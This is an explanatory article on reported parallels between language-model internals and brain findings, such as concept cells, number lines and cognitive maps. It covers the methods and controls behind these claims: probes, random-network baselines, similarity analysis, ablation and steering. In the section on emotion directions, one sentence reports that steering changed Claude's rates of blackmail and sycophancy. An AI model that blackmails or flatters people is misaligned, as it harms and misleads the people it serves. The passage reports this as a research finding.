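# Human-like neural and cognitive signatures reported in language models: concept cells, mental number lines and cognitive maps

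## Language models, brain recordings and the parallels reported between them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing by having it predict each piece from the ones before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The training objective does not refer to brains, but researchers who examine the numbers inside these models report structures that resemble features of human and animal brains, or patterns in human behaviour.

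Four of the reported parallels recur in the literature. Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person, place or thing across pictures, written names and spoken names. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report "entity cells" in language models that respond to one named entity across prompts and spellings. The mental number line is the hypothesis that people represent numbers as positions on an ordered scale, where larger numbers sit closer together. Several groups describe a similar compression inside models. A cognitive map is a representation of how places connect that lets an animal or person work out routes never taken before. Researchers found that they could read a city's rough latitude and longitude from a model's internal state, and have since looked for a counterpart to cognitive maps in models. Brain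 imaging shows regions that respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic, and some researchers report separate sets of model units for language, for reasoning and for thinking about other minds.

### From text to the next token

A language model cannot work on letters directly, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, each with its own number. The splits need not fall between the meaningful parts of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. In the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "Tower" would probably stay whole, while "Eiffel" might be split.

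Each token number picks out one row of a large table, and that row is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the case of Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta. (The "7B" stands for about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.) The list then passes through a stack of layers; Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba that comes up often in this research, has 28. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens in each. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block) transforms each token's list on its own. Neither block overwrites the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

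x′ = x + Attention(x, together with the lists at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running total is the residual stream. Each token has its own list, which every layer reads from and adds to. After any layer, the list equals the token's original row of the table plus everything added so far.

In the phrase "the Eiffel Tower is located in", the token "Tower" enters the first layer as the same list of numbers it would have in "the Tower of London". In later layers, attention can add information from "Eiffel", so that the list comes to represent one particular monument, but not from "located", because a token receives information only from the tokens before it. Researchers studying how a model represents a named thing therefore usually record at the last token of the name, and usually some layers above the first. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that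 the tokenizer of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, split 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures into more than one token, so the last position holds only the end of such a name before the first layer.

The prediction comes from the last token of the text, "in". A final table of weights turns that token's list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. A competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure.

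### Neurons and directions

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that part of a model produces while processing an input. Two kinds of activation matter most for the parallels.

One belongs to the MLP neuron, a single unit in the middle of an MLP block. A neuron consists of two fixed lists of numbers, a detector v and an output w. The model multiplies each entry of the residual stream by the matching entry of v, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function g, which might for instance turn every negative value into zero. The result, n = g(v·x), is the neuron's activation for that token. The block's total output is then

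MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

with one term per neuron. So a neuron measures how well the residual stream matches one pattern, and adds a second pattern in proportion to the match. (Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated design in which the activation is a product of two such measurements, but its role is the same.) Qwen2.5-7B has nearly 19,000 neurons in each of its 28 layers, more than half a million in all. The word has a looser use as well: Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component, the residual stream included, and a reader who goes back to older papers will meet it in that sense.

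The distinction has a mathematical basis. Inside the MLP block, the function g acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The residual stream has no such step. If one rotated all of its dimensions together and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would behave identically, even though every coordinate would hold a different number. There is thus little reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

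A language model may represent a concept or quantity as a direction, which is a pattern across many dimensions of the residual stream. Researchers measure how strongly a direction φ is present in an activation h by taking the dot product φ·h, and they strengthen the concept by adding a multiple of φ to h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this field, calls the idea that models encode concepts this way the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the survey lists enough counterexamples to make it hard to defend. The weak version, that some concepts have such directions, has good support. Using directions also avoids a practical problem with neurons, many of which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

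### Word vectors with and without context

Long before the current models, researchers represented words as lists of numbers. A static word embedding assigns each word one fixed list, learned from which other words tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. One widely used set, GloVe, has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, learned from 6 billion tokens of encyclopedia and news text. A sentence can be represented by the average of its words' lists, which ignores word order.

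In an example from Barenholtz, "sharp" has the same static embedding in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". In a language model, a word's list of numbers also starts out the same wherever the word occurs, but attention then mixes in the words before it, so "pain" after "sharp" differs from "pain" after "dull". Keller and Eisenmann describe the same process for "bat", whose list may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. An activation computed in context can therefore carry information about a particular use of a word that a static embedding lacks. Static embeddings are useful for comparison because anything a researcher can recover from them was available from word associations alone, without any network processing the sentence.

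### Recording from a brain and from a model

Neuroscientists have spent decades studying what single cells respond to and how populations of cells encode a quantity, and the concepts and methods they developed carry over to artificial networks. For example, *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the outputs of MLP neurons as if they were signals from a brain scanner, and applies a technique that brain imagers use to separate a mixed recording into a few networks of units that are active together.

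Researchers have far less access to the neurons in a human brain than to the internals of a language model. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (Darcher, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that is large for human single-cell work. The team recorded 46 epilepsy patients watching a feature film. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures, and chose the locations solely on clinical grounds. The team excluded 17 patients because playback was interrupted. The remaining 29 yielded 2,286 neurons, between 30 and 137 per person, but 1,096 of these are "multi-units", signals in which the team could not separate one cell from its neighbours.

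*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) describes how much more access researchers have to artificial networks than to brains. They can record every neuron without noise, for as many inputs as they like, and the neurons will be unchanged the next day. They can look up the strength of every connection, and silence a neuron or set it to a chosen value with a line of code. Different laboratories can also study the same neuron in the same network, whereas a cell in a patient's brain can't be recorded again once the electrodes are removed. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) also contrasts brains with systems where researchers have "perfect access to every computation".

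Researchers can have full access to a model's internals and still not understand its behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may correctly identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss several others that contribute to it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also objects to the analogy between artificial and biological neurons, because a biological neuron's signal is closer to a complex message than to a single number. It cites 2021 work that needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. This objection counts against any claim that a model neuron works like a brain cell, but it does not settle whether the two can respond to the same things, which is what most of the parallels assert.

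### Three questions for every report

For each reported structure, we can ask whether it is present in the model, whether it is more than the statistics of the text already supply, and whether the model uses it. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no or unclear for the others. Work on emotion, which lies outside the four parallels, illustrates this.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for the other emotions, and reported that the resulting directions predict what a character feels. This is evidence that the model's activations contain structure related to emotion. But a model has so many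 neurons, layers and directions to test that some can seem to match by chance. For example, if a test for number-tuned neurons wrongly passes one in a thousand neurons unrelated to number, running it on all of Qwen2.5-7B would produce about 530 false positives. Researchers guard against this by choosing their neuron, layer or direction on one set of items and scoring it on a held-out set.

The ban on naming the emotion in the stories was supposed to show that the directions capture concepts and not just words. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz tested this reasoning on 709 stories that a different model had written to the same instructions, covering twelve emotions. The test represented each story as the average of its words' static embeddings, without running a language model on the text. These averages assigned 41% to 51% of stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared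 with about 8% expected by chance. Stories about grief apparently share vocabulary even when they never use the word "grief". Nobody has scored Claude on these same stories, so the result doesn't show that static embeddings match it. But it does show that the ban on emotion words is not enough to prove the model went beyond word associations. For every parallel, if static embeddings recover the structure as well as the model does, the structure is no evidence of anything beyond such associations. If the model does better, it may have something further, or it may have learned richer associations from far more text.

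A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some property, can show that the property is decodable, meaning recoverable from the activations, but later layers may not use it. To test whether the model uses the structure, researchers intervene by steering (adding a direction to the residual stream) or by ablation (silencing or reversing chosen neurons), and check whether the output changes as predicted. Sofroniew and colleagues did this and report that their emotion directions influenced Claude's behaviour, including its rates of blackmail and sycophancy. The comparison with static embeddings cannot challenge this finding, because static embeddings have no behaviour to change. But the finding does not settle the question about text statistics, since a bundle of word associations can also drive behaviour. A direction that influences behaviour may also be only one of the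 ways a model encodes a concept. Barez and colleagues note that a model may encode refusal in several places and forms, of which researchers have found one.

### The models that researchers have studied

Running a model, recording from it and altering it all require its weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can do all three. Yona and colleagues ran their experiments on seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using a single graphics processor. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), the widest survey of the parallels, covers 17 open models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. Some are base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others have been trained further to follow instructions.

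The strongest models are closed. Their developers let outsiders send text in and get text back but don't release the weights, so only their own staff can record from the models in the way described here. For example, outsiders could check the emotion study's reasoning on other stories and with other tools, but they could not record from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

It is uncertain how far results from small open models apply to large closed ones. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker, more fragile support for the idea that they arrive at the same internal representations. Yona and colleagues found candidate entity cells in all seven of their models, but the clearest evidence that a model relies on these cells came from Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence was weaker and less consistent in models of nearly identical size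 from other families.

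## Probing, steering and ablation, and the controls they need

Researchers can look for brain-like structure in a language model by fitting a probe to its activations, comparing distances between activations with distances from another source, silencing some of its neurons, or adding a direction to its residual stream. All four methods can give a positive result when the model has no such structure. Wu and colleagues argue that the field reports many phenomena but uses too few controls, and their own steering experiment shows how a few ordinary choices can produce a finding.

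### Ridge probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the latitude of cities. The researcher runs the model on a phrase such as "The city of Paris" for each city, records the residual stream h at the last token, and looks for weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b close to the city's latitude y. A ridge probe, the usual choice for a continuous quantity, takes the weights that minimise

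Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over the cities. The second part penalises large weights. Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Wu and colleagues fitted probes of this kind to 45 cities. An activation with 4,096 entries gives a probe 4,096 weights to adjust, and without the penalty that is enough freedom to fit 45 latitudes exactly, or 45 random numbers. A close fit to the cities that set the weights is therefore no evidence of anything. Researchers score the probe on held-out cities instead, usually with

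R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for every city scores 0. Bad probes can score below 0.

Information about the held-out items can still leak in through the choice of settings. If a researcher tries 28 layers and reports the best test score, that score includes some luck. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing λ and the layer using only the training data. R² also tends to rise with the number of features, so Barenholtz compressed 4,096-number activations to 300 numbers before comparing them with 300-number word embeddings. Holding out a whole continent is a much harder test than holding out individual towns, because a probe that has learned only which country a place is in will do well on new towns from familiar countries.

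Even a good held-out score does not show that the model uses the information, that the information goes beyond word associations, or that training contributed to the score.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control for a probe is to shuffle the labels. The researcher gives each city another city's latitude, refits and scores the probe, and repeats this many times (200 in the audit by Wu and colleagues). If the shuffled scores are also high, something is wrong with the procedure. But almost any real relation between activations and latitude will produce a higher score than shuffled labels do, so researchers learn little about what the relation is when a probe passes this test.

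Shuffling also misses a problem that arises when the same word appears in both the training and the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe could recognise each word and memorise its usual tag, with no help from any grammatical information in the activations. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag at every occurrence, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get this right only by memorising. They then computed

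selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. Adding one hidden layer raised accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but raised accuracy on the random tags by 21.6 points, to 92.8%, so selectivity fell to 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have looked better only because word identity is easier to decode from it.

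Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task removes ambiguity by making "love" always a noun or always a verb, which leaves the task trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is not a clean measure of the probe's capacity. For many of the parallels, memorisation is hardly a concern. If each city appears only once in the data, for example, a probe can't get a held-out city right by memorising, and a control task amounts to shuffling the labels.

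### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. It returned spots in the fish's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem and proposes an equivalent of the fish: a network with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B such networks and computes

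p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can reach the conventional 0.05 threshold with little compute.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, an early model from Google, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still turns the same words into similar activations, so the average over a review roughly reflects which words it contains. Words like "awful" then help a probe predict whether the review is positive. In the second task, predicting parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers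 did better than those on the random networks.

The third task, which was closer to the parallels, used probes to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m, a very small open model. This time the random versions kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after a pass through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the end of the network the difference was much too large to be chance. A researcher who compared this model only with guessing would have credited its layers with a map that was mostly already in the embeddings.

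Researchers can build the comparison network in other ways, depending on the claim. For example, they can rotate all the dimensions of an activation together at random. This leaves a ridge probe's score unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and the penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector. But the rotation scrambles the individual coordinates, so it is a useful control for claims that single units, rather than whole patterns, carry a concept.

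Random networks have also caused trouble for sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use to search for concepts in a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, they had another language model write an explanation of it from passages where it was active, and then use that explanation to judge which marked words had really activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. (For the smallest, the random networks scored noticeably lower.)

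Heap and colleagues also ran a version in which each occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers as its embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. Much of the score seems to reflect features that pick out particular words, and a random network preserves those. A second measurement supports this, since features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks responded to more tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing real. This is a serious concern for comparisons between features and concept cells, because a detector for the word "Paris" and a detector for the city would both get a sensible explanation.

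A feature should also reappear when someone retrains the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared.

### Comparing two tables of distances

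A probe needs a quantity to predict, and there may be none when the question is whether a model organises a set of things as a brain does. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing activity patterns directly would first require a mapping between neurons and units, which is hard to establish and usually takes a separate experiment. Representational similarity analysis avoids both problems by measuring the distances between activity patterns within each system, then comparing those distances across systems.

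Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the steps. The researcher presents the same items to both systems and records each system's pattern of activity for every item. Within each system, the researcher then computes a distance for every pair of items, often

dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where r is the correlation between the two patterns. This gives one table of distances per system. Finally, the researcher ranks the pairs by distance in each table and correlates the ranks. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this recipe to compare image networks with human brain scans, recordings from monkeys and human similarity judgments. One of the tables can also come from the world itself, as here, where the numbers for the two models are invented:

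| Pair | Distance on the globe | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 340 km | 0.10 | 0 |
| Beijing–Tokyo | 2,100 km | 0.20 | 0 |
| London–Beijing | 8,100 km | 0.55 | 1 |
| Paris–Beijing | 8,200 km | 0.50 | 1 |
| London–Tokyo | 9,600 km | 0.60 | 1 |
| Paris–Tokyo | 9,700 km | 0.65 | 1 |

Model 1 gets the order right except for one swap, and its Spearman rank correlation with the globe is 0.94. Model 2 only separates Europe from Asia, yet its correlation is 0.83. Nili and colleagues recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, when a candidate predicts many ties, as Model 2 does. It distinguishes the two models better, at 0.87 against 0.53. Even so, a crude grouping can produce much of the correlation that would suggest a "map".

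To test for significance, the researcher shuffles the item names in one table and recomputes the correlation. Four cities have only 24 orderings, which is far too few, and the toolbox requires at least 20 items for this test. Nili and colleagues call passing it "a very low bar" because many different models will match some of the structure in a brain region. They advise comparing several candidate explanations and estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings.

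Searching through layers makes the problem worse. Comparing every layer of one 28-layer network with every layer of another gives 784 scores, and the best of them will look good even if the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling which items go together, repeating the entire search on the shuffled data, and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. The paper applies this correction to a well-known claim that, as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. Most of the convergence disappeared from measures of overall similarity, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

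Even with all these controls, a match or mismatch doesn't show whether two systems compute in the same way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that simple linear networks can compute the same function but have very different distance tables. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two small networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less like each other than like a network that computed only something easier. Easy features accounted for most of the variation in the activations, so they dominated the distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that these measures "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

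### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs a structure. The researcher picks a set of neurons, sets their activations to zero (nⱼ = 0) while the model runs, and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

Δ = L(with the neurons silenced) − L(intact)

L is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. A large Δ alone means little, because silencing thousands of neurons may hurt a model whatever those neurons do. The obvious control is to silence an equally large random set. A second is to test an ability that the silencing should not affect, since a higher loss on Chinese text is more interesting if the loss on English text stays the same. A third is to choose the neurons using one set of sentences and measure the damage on another. Wu and colleagues used all three controls in their work on neurons for particular languages.

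Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can give misleading results. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 on nearly every token and 3.5 on the tokens of interest. Setting it to zero removes the extra 0.5, but also a constant that later layers may depend on, and the model may fail because that constant is missing. Setting the neuron to its average value removes only the variation. The audit used zeros in its language experiment and lists ablation to the average among the checks still to do.

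The opposite error, finding no effect where the neurons do matter, is harder to rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Silencing one unit leaves the output correct because the other still carries the input. Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although silencing both destroys the function. Forcing either unit to 1 when X is 0 does reveal its influence, because the output changes to 1. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which neurons back each other up, and they have found that ablating parts they had identified as important sometimes leaves behaviour unchanged because other parts compensate. So if ablating an entity cell has no effect, the model may not be using the cell, or other neurons may be compensating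 for its loss.

### Difference-of-means steering

Steering tests whether adding a structure is enough to change what the model does. The researcher runs the model on sentences about a concept and on neutral sentences, averages the residual stream at a chosen layer for each set, and subtracts:

d = mean of h over the concept sentences − mean of h over the neutral sentences

The researcher then replaces h with h′ = h + αd while the model processes some other text. For example, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short everyday story. Without steering, a woman named Emily drinks her morning coffee and looks out at her garden. With a moderate amount of the Paris direction, she looks out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. With nearly twice as much, the text degenerates into repetitions of the word "Parisian".

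A large enough push in any direction will change the output, so one control is to add random directions of the same length. These won't catch a direction that promotes capital cities in general, or foreign travel. For that, the audit uses a wrong-concept control. It measures the effect of the Paris direction as the change in

log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words)

on six neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". The Paris direction has to raise this difference, the Tokyo direction has to lower it, and random directions must do neither. A concept passes only if all three conditions hold.

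A direction that simply made the scored words more likely would pass every control, so even a concept that passes may owe its success to vocabulary. The audit's scored words for Paris were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", and most of the sentences used to derive the Paris direction would naturally contain some of them. Wu and colleagues included sentences that describe the city without naming it, but their example, "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", contains "Eiffel". They acknowledge the problem and suggest leaving the name out of the sentences and scoring the effect on something other than words.

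### Why one coefficient is a different dose in each model

Studies usually report the strength of steering as the raw coefficient α. The trouble is that both d and h have different lengths in different models, so the same α can be a nudge in one and a shove in another. With invented lengths:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream, ‖h‖ | 50 | 100 |
| Length of the direction, ‖d‖ | 6 | 27 |
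| Length added by α = 2 | 12 | 54 |
| As a share of ‖h‖ | 24% | 54% |
| Length added by c = 0.2 (formula below) | 10 | 20 |
| As a share of ‖h‖ | 20% | 20% |

The experiment with α = 2 will make Model B look more steerable even if the two models respond identically to a push of the same relative size. The example's ratios of ‖d‖ to ‖h‖, 0.12 and 0.27, are the lowest and highest that Wu and colleagues found among the Qwen3 models.

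The length of d depends partly on how closely the differences between paired example sentences align in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences between the two examples in each pair had similar lengths across datasets, but their averages did not, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Two differences of length 10 average to length 10 if they point the same way, but only to about 7 if they are at right angles. The length of h also changes with depth and between model families.

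The remedy in the audit is to shrink or stretch d to length 1, written d̂ = d/‖d‖, and to set the strength as a fraction c of the residual stream's own length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Other groups use the same solution. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same formula for the same reason, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an equivalent ratio alongside the raw coefficient. Using one typical length for a whole layer also seems reasonable. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that, past the first three layers, the standard deviation of ‖h‖ across inputs was at most 8.5% of the mean in four models and at most 14.6% in a wider set of eight.

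An equal share of ‖h‖ may still not be an equal dose. If h already points partly along d̂, adding more of d̂ turns h less than it would if the two were at right angles. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) examines a method that sets the dose by the angle of the turn, and finds it less sensitive to the scale of the activations. Models may also differ in how strongly their later layers react to the same turn, and no choice of unit can correct for that.

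### The audit's steering experiment

Wu and colleagues tested steering, decoded maps, number neurons and language-selective neurons in all 17 of their models. Their main question was whether larger models are easier to steer. To avoid mixing families, they concentrated on five Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first used what they regard as a default procedure: the raw direction, a raw coefficient, a fixed layer, and the probability of a target word's first token as the measure of success. The effect of steering rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. They acknowledge that nobody had published this claim, and earlier work had found mixed results or a decline with size, but they argue that an ordinary pipeline could easily have produced it.

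The units may be one cause, for the reason just given. But the ratio of ‖d‖ to ‖h‖ went up and down across the five models with no clear relation to size, so it can't explain a steady rise alone. The measure of success may matter as much. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of the word "Paris" by 7.4 in two models. If the word's probability starts at 0.1% in the first model and 5% in the second, it rises to 0.7% and 28%. Judged by raw probability, the second model looks dozens of times more steerable. The difference in log-probability between target and control words is much less sensitive to the starting point.

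The third possible cause is the operating point, meaning the layer and strength of the steering. With strength in normalised units, the effect first grew with strength and then shrank as the steering began to damage the output. The best strength differed between models, and the effect also depended heavily on the layer. With the layer fixed at two-thirds of the model's depth and the strength at c = 1, the share of concepts that passed the controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% from the smallest model to the largest. These figures seem to come from an initial set of only eight concepts, so the gap between 25% and 50% may be just two concepts, and the figures are weak evidence that steerability collapses with size.

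The main analysis used 24 concepts covering cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. For each model, they tried three layers and five strengths, chose the best of the 15 combinations on three-quarters of the concepts, and scored it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this with a different quarter held out each time until every concept had been scored. This is the same precaution as choosing a probe's layer within the training data, and it matters at least as much for single neurons, whose apparent selectivity in the audit fell by about half or more on held-out data. The selected layer was at about 80% of the depth of every model, so the original choice of two-thirds depth had been too early for all of them.

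| Qwen3 model | Concepts that passed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 75% | 13.1 |

Steering clearly worked in every model, with an average effect of about 12. The effect rose by an estimated 0.31 with each doubling of the parameters (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which is about four and a half doublings, the estimated total rise is about 1.4, or about 3.3 at the top of the interval.

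The interval includes zero, but the paper doesn't treat this as proof that size makes no difference. It calls the result an "underpowered null" and estimates that ruling out a slope of +0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. There is reason for even more caution, because the interval comes from resampling concepts, which captures the uncertainty from having only 24 of them but treats the five models as fixed. The models were separate training runs, and the effect drops from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbours in the series. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, but its interval, from about −3.7 to +4.3, is too wide to show much about a trend in either direction.

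Wu and colleagues tested all four combinations of raw or normalised units with a fixed or held-out operating point, to find out which choice had created the original rise. All four tests used the same 24 concepts and measured success by the log-probability difference. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62). With normalised units and a held-out operating point, it was +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05), and the interval is wider because this test used three prompts per concept instead of six. The other two combinations were also flat. They conclude that the rise required raw units, the original measure of success and a fixed operating point together, so correcting any one of them removes it.

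The decomposition supports only part of that conclusion. All four combinations used the corrected measure of success, so they show that changing the measure was enough to make the trend lose significance. They do not show the effect of keeping the first-token probability and correcting only the units, or only the operating point. The raw, fixed combination also only just misses significance, with a slope not much smaller than the one in the corrected analysis. The experiment does establish that the default procedure's steady rise is no evidence for a scaling law, because the rise loses significance after a reasonable change to the measure.

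The larger models provide a check on whether steering works at all outside this one series. The effect was significant in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. The authors ran most of these models at reduced numerical precision to fit them into memory, and a comparison at 32 billion parameters suggests that this made little difference (4.9 against 4.3). They also used a coarser grid of layers and strengths, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those for the smaller models.

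Differences between model families were much larger than any trend with size. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, had an effect of 29.4, more than four times that of Qwen3-4B, which is almost the same size. In the Llama family the effect was 11.0 at 1 billion parameters, 13.1 at 3 billion and 11.0 at 8 billion. In the Phi family it fell from 29.4 at 3.8 billion to 17.8 at 14 billion, so someone who studied only the Phi models would have concluded that steerability declines with size.

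## What a concept cell is

Whether a language model contains anything like a concept cell depends on what concept cells do in humans, and neuroscientists still disagree about some of this. The cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need this region to form new memories of events. All recordings of concept cells come from epilepsy patients.

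### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients over 21 sessions. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The team identified the pictures that made at least one unit respond. In later sessions, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in those pictures. Patients saw about 89 pictures in all, each shown six times for one second at a time.

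For each unit and picture, the team counted the spikes (electrical pulses) between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and took the median of the six showings. A response had to reach at least two spikes and also exceed

mean baseline activity + 5 standard deviations

A threshold this strict makes sense because testing 993 units on about 89 pictures each creates some 88,000 chances for a false positive. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

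A neuron that responds to one photograph of Jennifer Aniston may be responding to her hair or the background. The team therefore measured how well a unit's spike counts separated all pictures of a person from all other pictures. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random picture of the person produces more spikes than a random other picture, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They called a unit invariant if its value was higher than those for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 51 units that passed, 38 did so for people, six for landmark buildings, five for animals and two for foods.

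One neuron in a patient's left hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. It also responded to the printed words "Halle Berry", which share no visual features with her face.

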